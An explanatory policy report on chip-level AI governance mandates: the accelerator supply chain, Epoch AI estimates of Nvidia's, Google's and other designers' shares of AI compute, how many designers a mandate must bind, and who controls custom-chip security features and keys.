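# Nvidia, custom AI chips and how many designers a chip-level mandate must bind

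## What is a chip-level mandate, and why does the number of chip designers matter?

A chip-level mandate is a legal duty to equip AI chips with a stated security or verification feature, or to use one that the chips already have. Here, "AI chip" means an AI accelerator, a data-centre processor that does the calculations for training and running AI models. The term excludes the chips in phones, cars and games consoles. For example, a government might require every advanced accelerator to be able to show where it is, or to stop working once a licence runs out.

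For years the American company Nvidia designed nearly all the accelerators on the open market, so a mandate on Nvidia alone would have covered most of what AI developers could buy. That has become less true. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists among its competitors Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft, which have internal teams designing accelerators for their own platforms, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Fortune (2025) named Google and Meta as customers of Broadcom, an American company that helps others develop their own accelerators, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was also working with Broadcom. A mandate that binds only Nvidia would not cover any of these companies' own chips. Whether that gap matters depends on who controls a chip's features and what the mandate is for.

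### From architecture to operation

An accelerator begins as an architecture, a set of decisions about what the chip will compute, how much memory it can reach, how it connects to other chips and which security features it carries. The designer is the company that makes these decisions and under whose name the chip is sold or put into use. Nvidia designed the H100, which analysts use as a yardstick for AI computing capacity. The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of processor first developed for drawing images that turned out to suit neural networks. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell general-purpose GPUs to many buyers, who use them for many kinds of work.

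In the next step, physical design, engineers turn the architecture into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can produce. Nvidia does this work itself but owns no chip factories, so it sends the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Nvidia names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries that make its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. CoWoS, a packaging technology, joins processor and memory in one unit. Contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products.

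Nvidia typically delivers its chips already built into modules, subsystems or whole racks. Some of its direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, which sell them on to other companies. The chips end up with operators. The largest operators, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, while neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Most AI developers rent chips. An Nvidia GPU can therefore pass through several companies in several countries before it runs a model, and it could be diverted at each handover.

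A custom chip follows the same route, with different companies at the start and end. Custom chips, which engineers also call ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), are accelerators that serve one company's own workloads, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. Fortune describes Broadcom's custom chips as cheaper than Nvidia's and better suited to their buyers' needs. SiliconANGLE quoted Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, on a further motive, which is that many AI companies would "prefer to control their own destiny".

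The hyperscaler designs such a chip but usually shares the engineering with a design partner such as Broadcom or Marvell, which turns the architecture into something a foundry can manufacture and often orders the production as well. In an April 2026 filing, Broadcom announced a long-term agreement with Google to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs, and a second agreement, which could run through 2031, to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks. A supplier that does this much of the work may also be partly responsible for a chip's features, though the announcement does not make clear to what extent.

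Merchant and in-house chips also differ in where they end up. Merchant chips go to outside buyers, while in-house chips stay in their designer's own data centres. The distinction is blurred, because outsiders can evidently do a great deal of work on in-house chips without buying them. Broadcom told investors in late 2025, according to a transcript by VectorShift, that Apple, Cohere and SSI were using Google's TPUs through its cloud. Under arrangements Broadcom announced in April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will have access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based capacity from 2027.

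A government could demand records at nearly every step of this route, but a feature inside the silicon has to be included from the start. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that much of what makes these chips hard to manufacture also makes them hard to modify afterwards. For some features, a change to the chip's built-in software may be enough if the hardware already has a protected area for keys and code, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In both cases, the designer has to do the first part of the work.

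Fitting a separate security device next to a finished chip would partly avoid the need to involve the designer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the device would take one or two years to develop, plus a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips, which would be faster than creating a new accelerator. But somebody must first find the existing chips, through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers. A rule on new chips can cover all of them by using bottlenecks in the supply chain.

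### Three purposes

Three features recur in the proposals. Location verification means checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be, for instance by timing its reply to a signed challenge from a server at a known place. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software. Usage metering is a tamper-resistant count of the computation a chip has performed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, the H100 already contains performance counters that engineers could adapt for metering. The same features can serve different goals, some of which require a mandate to cover more of the world's hardware than others.

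**Stopping diversion.** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers have reached controlled countries anyway. Location verification would let honest owners show at little expense that they still have their chips, and would let the authorities detect when a chip turned up in the wrong place. It might also lead to looser controls, because a government that could see where chips ended up would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries for fear of smuggling. To stop diversion, a mandate must cover the chips that smugglers can get hold of and that forbidden buyers would want. Accelerators that go straight from the assembly line to their designer's own buildings are less likely targets, so a rule on merchant chips alone could prevent much of the diversion.

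**Proving what a developer did.** A regulator, or a rival government that has signed a treaty, may want to know how much computation went into a model. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A signed count from the chips would make such a report more credible than the developer's word alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the main advantage of on-chip features is that they measure directly what the chips are doing, while other methods must infer it from outside. It also calls the hardware-security problems severe and unsolved.

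A developer can prove its good conduct only if the verifier can account for all the chips it uses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively and conceal part of its training unless the verifier knows which devices took part. If a company splits its work between Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs but only the GPUs carry meters, the signed counts will be accurate but omit the work done on the TPUs. The company could not prove its good conduct on that work even if it wanted to. But the verifier can ignore most of the world's chip owners, because only a handful of developers work on frontier AI.

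Some proposals would build limits on what chips can do into the hardware. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a cryptographic licence, which expires after a set amount of computation. A networking limit caps the traffic between chips so that nobody can join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement of this kind "highly speculative" and would reserve remote disabling for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

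Limits need the widest coverage of all, because anyone who wants to escape them will look for a chip without them. Even small gaps in coverage can undermine a limit. For networking limits, O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could serve as a bridge between clusters that are supposed to be separate, carrying the averaged updates from which a model learns. An attacker would have to break into those devices first, which a developer with access to unrestricted accelerators would not need to do.

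A mandate that bound only Nvidia might be enough to counter smuggling but leave gaps in any proof of what a developer did. It would do almost nothing to limit a company that trains its models on chips it designs itself.

### The argument from concentration

Why would anyone try to govern AI through its chips in the first place? Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes, answered in February 2024 by comparing computing power ("compute") with the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to recall. Compute has four properties that make it more tractable:

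- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone adds cooling, storage or networking.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can cut other people off from it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time.
- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- Its supply chain is concentrated in very few companies.

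The fourth property strengthens the other three. It makes chips easier to detect and count. A government that wants to know who owns how much compute could require producers, sellers and resellers to record every transfer of an AI chip in a registry. With few producers, the registry starts from a nearly complete list, and a secret supply of unregistered "ghost chips" is unlikely because advanced factories are hard to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same point, counting fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that made chips in the most advanced classes (below 14 nanometres) as of 2023. Withholding chips also works better, because a buyer turned away by one dominant supplier has almost nowhere else to go, and high barriers to entry prevent new suppliers from appearing quickly.

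The market figures behind this argument are dated. Sastry and colleagues reported that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below, with Samsung making the rest. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia had more than 90% of data-centre GPU design, according to sources from 2021 and 2023. In May 2025 O'Gara and colleagues named the same three dominant companies and added that the supply chain lies mostly in countries allied with the United States. They also noted that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule on them could leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. However, they adapted their chart of concentration from Sastry and colleagues' 2024 chart, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier figures.

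The figure for Nvidia is also a share of GPU design only. It leaves out Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs, however many of them Google runs. So even when the figure was current, it could not show how much of the world's AI compute Nvidia had designed.

Most of the argument still holds for custom chips. They take up as much floor space as Nvidia's and draw power on the same scale, and inspectors can count them just as well. Their designers depend on the same few advanced foundries, which depend on the same lithography machines. But custom chips cast doubt on the premise that one company designs nearly all the chips. A mandate about chip features depends on that premise in particular, because features are added during design. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the supply chain's structure could change and affect governability.

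A chip-level mandate takes more work when there are more chip designers. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts among the open challenges, because a mechanism has to adapt to each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted designers and manufacturers among the obstacles to confidence in a chip's security, so someone has to examine the hardware of each additional designer. Custom chips also weaken the assumption that the supplier and the user are different companies with different interests. Nvidia can refuse to ship to a developer that breaks the rules. But Google designs the TPUs on which it trains its Gemini models, so it would be building the meter that measures its own use.

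### Number of designers and coverage

The more designers a mandate has to bind, the more work it takes to write and negotiate the mandate and to inspect for compliance. The number of designers is different from the mandate's coverage, which is the share of AI computing capacity made up of chips from the designers it binds. If designer *i* accounts for a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of total capacity, coverage is the sum of *s<sub>i</sub>* over the bound designers. Capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, with chips compared by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

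A mandate can cover a market with many chip designers more easily than one with few, if a handful of the many hold most of the capacity. In one hypothetical market, 24 designers share the capacity: one has 60%, three have 10% each, and twenty have 0.5% each. A mandate on the largest four covers 90% of capacity. In a second hypothetical market, five designers have 20% each, so a mandate on four of them covers 80%.

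A mandate's coverage also depends on the total it is measured against, and the right total depends on the mandate's purpose. If the mandate is meant to prevent diversion, the total is the computing capacity that changes hands. If it is meant to provide proof about a particular developer, the total is that developer's fleet of chips. If it is meant to enforce limits, the total is every chip that could be used to train a frontier model, including chips that never leave their designer's buildings.

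## How many designers account for most of the world's AI compute?

Nvidia and Google designed about 85% of the AI computing capacity that chip companies had delivered by the end of 2025, according to the most complete public data, from the research organisation Epoch AI. With AMD the share rises to about 91%, and with Amazon to more than 96%. These figures are estimates, because most chip companies do not publish how many accelerators they ship. Some of the conclusions would change if the estimates were slightly wrong.

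Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covered five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and put their combined total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a second Chinese designer, and raised the total to about 20 million by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumed a three-month delay between sale and use, which would leave about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

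### Estimating each designer's sales

For most designers, Epoch AI estimates the revenue from each chip, then divides it by the chip's average price to get the number sold.

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports its data-centre computing revenue every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. It assumes that an H100 or its successor, the H200, cost between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024.

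Nvidia has also given direct shipment figures to check against. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers instead would raise Nvidia's share of all capacity by one or two percentage points.

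Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, so the estimate starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, with about 65% from custom accelerators and the rest from networking. Google probably accounted for around 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion.

Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs *c* to make and the supplier keeps a fraction *m* of the price as gross profit, the price is *c* / (1 − *m*). A TPU v7, which entered production in the second half of 2025, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a 60% margin, the price would be between $11,500 and $13,750. Epoch AI uses a median of $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, and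 at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

AMD reports its accelerator sales together with those of its ordinary server processors. But it disclosed that accelerator sales passed $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI infers the quarterly figures from that disclosure, product launches and remarks to investors.

The estimate for Amazon has already needed a large correction. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main accelerator at the time, at 2.5 million, based partly on satellite data about two groups of data-centre buildings. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. Epoch AI still leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because it has too little information about volumes.

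There is no usable revenue figure for Huawei, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which differ by a factor of four for 2025.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean much, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It compares them by their 8-bit operations because the large AI developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic for both training and running models. A designer's total capacity is then

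*C* = Σ *n<sub>k</sub>* × (*o<sub>k</sub>* / *o*<sub>H100</sub>)

where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of chips of model *k* and *o<sub>k</sub>* is that model's peak speed. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figures in Epoch AI's table imply a ratio of about 2.5 for Nvidia's B300, which belongs to the Blackwell generation, 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 0.67 for Trainium2. The H20, which Nvidia weakened so that it could legally sell it in China, counts as only 0.15.

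This comparison is based on specifications and ignores how much memory a chip has, how fast it can read that memory and how reliable its software is. According to Epoch AI, the conversion works best for training, which is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic. It works less well for inference (running a finished model), which depends more on memory.

Epoch AI also gives error ranges for its sales estimates. It repeats each calculation with different plausible values for prices, margins and product mix, and reports the range that contains 90% of the results. It says most of these ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Nvidia's are narrower. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated B300 sales at 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.16 to 1.61 million, and TPU v7 sales at about 119,000, with a range from 56,000 to 183,000.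 It gave no range for Amazon, the designer whose figure turned out to be furthest off.

### Shares and coverage

Nvidia's share of all the capacity in the table fell from 100% in early 2022 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Part of that fall is due to gaps in the early records. Epoch AI initially tracked only Nvidia, then added Google's chips in late 2022 and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024. Comparing Nvidia with Google alone avoids most of this problem. Nvidia had 87% of the two companies' combined capacity at the end of 2023, 83% a year later and 78% at the end of 2025.

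Epoch AI's January table has incomplete data for the fourth quarter of 2025, so the table below takes that quarter's sales from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Voronoi's figures cover the whole quarter in the same unit, and those for Huawei and Amazon are consistent with Epoch AI's. The accumulated stock is about 20.5 million H100-equivalents, which is the sum of the quarter's sales and Epoch AI's central estimates up to September 2025, with Amazon's total corrected to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

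| Designer | Share of stock, end of 2025 | Running total | Share of sales, Q4 2025 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Google | 18.4% | 84.9% | 21.6% | 87.2% |
| AMD | 6.1% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| Amazon | 5.5% | 96.5% | 4.9% | 97.1% |
| Huawei | 3.5% | 100% | 2.9% | 100% |

By either measure, a mandate has to bind two designers to reach 80% coverage, three to reach 90% and four to reach 95%. Without the correction for Amazon, using the old figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Nvidia's share of the stock would be 64% and Amazon would overtake AMD for third place, but these counts would not change. They are also the same for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's table. The published shares for that quarter were 61% for Nvidia, 20% for Google, 10% for Amazon, 5% for AMD and 3% for Huawei.

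A year earlier, a mandate would have had to bind more companies. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia had 61% of sales, Google 13%, AMD 12%, Amazon 10% and Huawei 3%. Covering 80% of sales would have taken three designers, and covering 90% would have taken four, who together had about 97%. Since then, Google has gained share mainly from AMD and Amazon, while Nvidia's share has stayed between about 61% and 66%. So far, the growth of custom chips has created one large second designer more than it has created many small ones.

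The newest figures continue this pattern. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* cites Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped from April to June 2026 and Google for 25.4%, a combined 87.9%. If the four other designers in Epoch AI's data shared the remaining 12.1%, the largest of them had at least 3%, so three designers would again have been enough for 90%. We can't tell whether four would have reached 95% without the individual shares.

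For a mandate that applies only to new chips, the sales columns matter more at first, because the mandate would not affect the existing stock. But new chips soon make up most of the stock. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, says that the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. More than 60% of the mid-2026 total must therefore have come from chips less than a year old. If growth continued at that pace, a mandate that bound the right designers would reach most of the world's capacity about a year after it took effect.

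### Why other market shares differ

Anyone who looks up Nvidia's market share will find figures from under 65% to 95%. Much of the difference comes from what the sources count. Epoch AI's table lists numbers of chips and estimated prices as well as computing power, so it can show the effect within a single quarter. These are the shares for July to September 2025, with the corrected estimate for Amazon:

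| Designer | Chips | Computing power | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42% | 64% | 79% |
| Google | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| Amazon | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| AMD | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 8% | 4% | 7% |

Nvidia's share is lowest by number of chips because its chips are more powerful than most others. It is highest by spending because outside buyers pay Nvidia's full profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and its table assumes a selling price of $37,000. Google and Amazon pay suppliers much less for their own chips. At the table's prices, one H100-equivalent costs about $17,000 on a B300 and about $5,000 on a TPU v7. Market share in dollars therefore understates the importance of custom chips for a rule about computing capacity.

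Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, which is between its share of computing power and its share of spending. Analyst Jon Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* counts 108 companies that make AI processors and attributes 95% of the market to one of them. That share is plausible if the market excludes in-house chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia received about 95% of spending on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, or 87% if Huawei's chips are included. Most of the 108 companies hardly affect how much compute a mandate would cover.

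Tom's Hardware also reports a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. The forecast has shipments of custom chips growing by 44.6% that year and those of merchant GPUs by 16.1%. If those rates apply to servers and there are no other types, the custom share in 2025 was about 24%. Google and Amazon together had a similar share of computing power in the third quarter of 2025, about 27%, but 45% of the chips and 10% of the spending. The similarity may be a coincidence, because servers vary in computing power. An older Nvidia server typically holds eight H100s, while one of its newer racks holds 72 Blackwell chips.

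Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI research cites each kind of chip, projects about 49,000 citations for 2026 and calls Nvidia the default. These counts are evidence of which chips publishing researchers use, but they are a poor measure of Google's or Amazon's capacity, most of which does work that never appears in a paper.

Epoch AI has begun to use a second measure, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is carrying out long tasks on its own. The calculation assumes that the model already has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) in memory and must process about 1,000 new ones for each request, so the result depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that in mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity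 for this kind of work but only 50% of its peak computing power, while the TPU v7 had about 14% of the capacity. These two product families alone made up 87%, so two designers would be enough to reach 80% on this measure too.

The new measure depends heavily on its assumptions. When Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, a large language model, Nvidia's GB300 system achieved only about half the predicted output. The measure also describes only one type of use. Peak operations are still the better guide for a mandate meant to limit the training of new models.

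The number of chips is a poor measure of coverage, but it affects how much work enforcement takes. A registry has to record every chip, and an inspector may have to check a sample, however powerful the chips are. Covering 80% of chips takes three designers, and covering 90% takes four, including Huawei.

### Designers missing from the data

Epoch AI leaves out several designers, including Microsoft and Meta. It thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on estimates of how much memory and packaging capacity the industry uses, general knowledge of the market, and research into individual companies that it describes as mostly limited and shallow.

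Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably from the two older generations, which have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Even if there were 900,000 and each matched an H100, they would have made up only about 4% of the stock at the end of 2025, so the real share must be much lower. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI says both companies make far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon do.

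Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, which would have added about 1% to the stock. Epoch AI doubts that sales were that high, because Intel wrote off $361 million of unsold Gaudi inventory in mid-2025. The data also omit start-ups such as Cerebras, which has a large contract with OpenAI, and Groq, which expected $500 million in revenue in 2025 before Nvidia in effect took it over. OpenAI's own chip doesn't affect the 2025 figures, because its first deployment was planned for the second half of 2026.

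None of these companies is large, but some of the results above are close enough to a threshold that small omissions matter. Nvidia, Google and AMD have 91.0% of the tracked stock. If the missing designers had slightly more than 1% of the true total, those three would fall below 90%, and a mandate would have to bind a fourth designer to reach it. The four designers that reach 95% would fall short if the missing share were above 1.6%. Nvidia and Google, however, would still reach 80% if up to 5.8% were missing.

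If the missing designers had the full 10%, every other designer's share would shrink by a tenth. Reaching 80% would then take three designers, and reaching 90% would take all five in the table, which together would fall short of 95%. The safest conclusion is that two or three designers are enough for 80%, but complete or nearly complete coverage could also require many small ones.

### The Chinese designers

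An American mandate could bind Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, but not Huawei or Cambricon. At the end of 2025, the four American designers had about 96% of the tracked stock of AI compute, and the two Chinese designers had about 3.6%.

Huawei accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes sales of about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. It relies mainly on SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which projected 805,000 chips. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, with a larger proportion of the weaker 910B. The US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000, which would put Huawei's share of the stock below 2% if it were right for all Ascend chips. But the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, and until the United States tightened its export rules, Huawei depended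 on TSMC for the processors inside its chips and on foreign suppliers for the memory.

Cambricon is much smaller. Its annual report for 2025 gives total sales of 117,436 chips, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of them to the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre accelerator. Each Siyuan 590 counts as about 0.26 of an H100, so these chips and the roughly 25,000 from 2024 make about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.2% of the stock. The data omit Alibaba and Baidu, which Nvidia names among its Chinese competitors, so the true Chinese share is somewhat higher than these figures show.

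Chinese companies also use chips that American companies designed. By September 2025 Nvidia had sold about 380,000 H100-equivalents of the chips it made for China (the A800, H800 and H20), about half the combined total for Huawei and Cambricon. A rule on new chips would come too late for these, which are already in use, but it could apply to later sales, such as the H200s that Nvidia was preparing to sell in China in 2026.

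The Chinese designers' 3.6% share amounts to about 740,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, so the Chinese designers' chips would be equal to nearly a fifth of that. These chips are spread over many owners, which makes it harder to use them all for one model. But a mandate meant to limit training everywhere would need China's agreement even if it bound every American designer.

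## Who designs a custom chip, and who can be held responsible for its features?

A mandate on custom chips could bind either the designer or the design partners that share the engineering. The designer is the safer choice, because a working security feature needs hardware, software and secret keys, and a partner may control only part of the hardware. Partners could still help a regulator, because they know who is ordering chips and how many, and they could refuse to supply any that lack a required feature.

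### How Google and its partners make a TPU

Google's TPU is the largest custom-chip programme. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design, manages the supply chain and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom.

The trade press often describes these roles more loosely. Tom's Hardware calls Broadcom "the dominant custom AI chip architect", and InvestorPlace, an investment site, calls Broadcom and Marvell the leading designers of custom chips, although it adds that their customers provide the specifications. Broadcom describes its own role more modestly in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice to investors about its agreement with Google, where it undertakes to "develop and supply" TPUs. A legislator who used the word "designer" as the trade press does could bind the wrong company.

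Broadcom is also no longer Google's only partner. The eighth generation of TPUs has two versions, the 8t for large-scale training and the 8i mainly for inference. *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gives estimates by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. He says that MediaTek of Taiwan does the partner's share of the design work on the 8t and Broadcom does it on the 8i. He expects MediaTek to supply 45–50% of all TPUs in 2027 and 55–60% in 2029, and says that it has exclusive orders for two ninth-generation chips and one tenth-generation chip. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing list of partners. Kuo's figures come from his own supply-chain research, so they are less reliable than a company's disclosures.

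Marvell became Google's third partner in July 2026, when the two companies signed an agreement. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists AI inference accelerators, storage and network controllers, and memory chips that do some computing themselves, all of which "attach to the TPU ecosystem". InvestorPlace had earlier repeated a report that Google was discussing a new TPU with Marvell. The filing does not call any of the products a TPU, but an inference accelerator could well count as an AI chip under a mandate.

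Google now has three partner companies for its chips, and how they divide the work may change with each generation. Google is the only company involved in all of the chips.

### Security features, firmware and keys

Before a chip can prove where it is or what it has been running, someone has to specify its security block (the protected circuits that include the root of trust) and write its firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip and operates its features). Different companies can do these jobs, but neither job gives a company lasting control over the chip, because that control depends mainly on who holds the cryptographic keys.

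In a typical design, the root of trust contains a public key that nobody can change after manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if it was signed with the matching private key. Whoever holds the private key therefore decides which firmware the chip can run. Attestation needs a second kind of key, unique to each chip, and a company that the verifier trusts must vouch that this key belongs to a genuine chip.

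Suppose a government ordered Broadcom to add location verification to TPUs already in use. If Google held the signing key, Broadcom could write suitable firmware, but the TPUs would reject it unless Google signed it. If Broadcom held the key, Google would need Broadcom's help with every update, and a mandate on Google alone might not be enough. The two companies could also divide the work, with Broadcom loading the chip keys during production and Google running the service that confirms those keys are genuine.

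Neither Broadcom's filing nor Marvell's specifies who is responsible for any of these tasks. Both are short notices for investors, so the omission is little evidence of what the contracts contain. A regulator would have to either ask the companies for the contract terms before deciding whom to bind, or place the duty on whoever holds the signing key.

There is better evidence about who decides whether a chip should have a security feature. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of the 8t for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. According to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), the 8tx is meant for government agencies and regulated industries and will be available in 2027. Google's chip chief, Amin Vahdat, said it was a reconfigured chip rather than completely new silicon,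 made for tasks customers had been requesting. Google evidently chose both the feature and its market. If Kuo is right about the 8t, the partner for this chip is MediaTek, so a mandate on Broadcom would not cover the TPU that Google sells specifically for its security.

A customer also influenced the design of Microsoft's Maia 200. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip was about six months late, partly because OpenAI, which uses it through Microsoft, had asked for changes that made simulations of the design unstable. The designer decides whether to accept such requests, though a partner may have to carry them out.

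Some security features also involve the maker of another chip. Google's 8tx works with AMD chips as part of a collaboration between the two companies. OpenAI's accelerators also sit beside AMD host processors, the general-purpose chips that run the rest of a server (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*). If a mandate required proof about a whole server, Google or OpenAI might need AMD's cooperation to provide it.

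### Who owns the finished chip

Google designs, owns and operates the TPUs it buys for its own data centres, but other arrangements split these roles between companies. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, disclosed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion. The leases are probably for TPUs, since Broadcom had announced in April that Anthropic would get TPU capacity through it. A lessor normally owns what it leases out, so Broadcom or its financial partners may own chips that Google designed and Anthropic operates.

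Kuo says that OpenAI buys its TPUs outright, which is simpler than Anthropic's mix of leasing and buying. He expects OpenAI to take the version that MediaTek works on and Anthropic the version that Broadcom works on. The two AI developers could therefore use chips from the same Google family that have different owners and were developed with different partners.

Who owns a chip has little effect on who can build a feature into it, but matters more for duties that begin after delivery, such as answering location checks or reporting a sale. If Broadcom leased TPUs to Google, it could write those duties into the contract and threaten to take the chips back, but it would have no such power over TPUs it had sold.

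### The other custom chips

Amazon does more of the design work itself than Google does. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip company that Amazon bought in 2015, develops Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also uses Marvell and the Taiwanese design company Alchip, but Epoch AI says this work is reportedly much less lucrative for them than the TPU is for Broadcom. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, a low figure that Epoch AI finds plausible because Amazon keeps so much of the design in-house.

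OpenAI is the newest of the large designers. In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip they took from design to production in nine months. OpenAI says the architecture is built around its own vision of how language models will run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) notes that the head of OpenAI's chip team, Richard Ho, had worked on Google's TPUs, so the company had experience to draw on.

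The table shows the five largest American programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| Chip | Designer | Known design partners | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom and MediaTek; Marvell for attached chips | Eighth generation introduced in 2026; two further versions due in 2027 |
| Trainium | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | Marvell and Alchip | Trainium3 available since December 2025; Trainium4 planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
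| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell, according to Tom's Hardware | Maia 200 in use since January 2026 |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | Two older generations in wide use; four more planned by the end of 2027 |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | Unveiled in June 2026; OpenAI has begun to deploy it |

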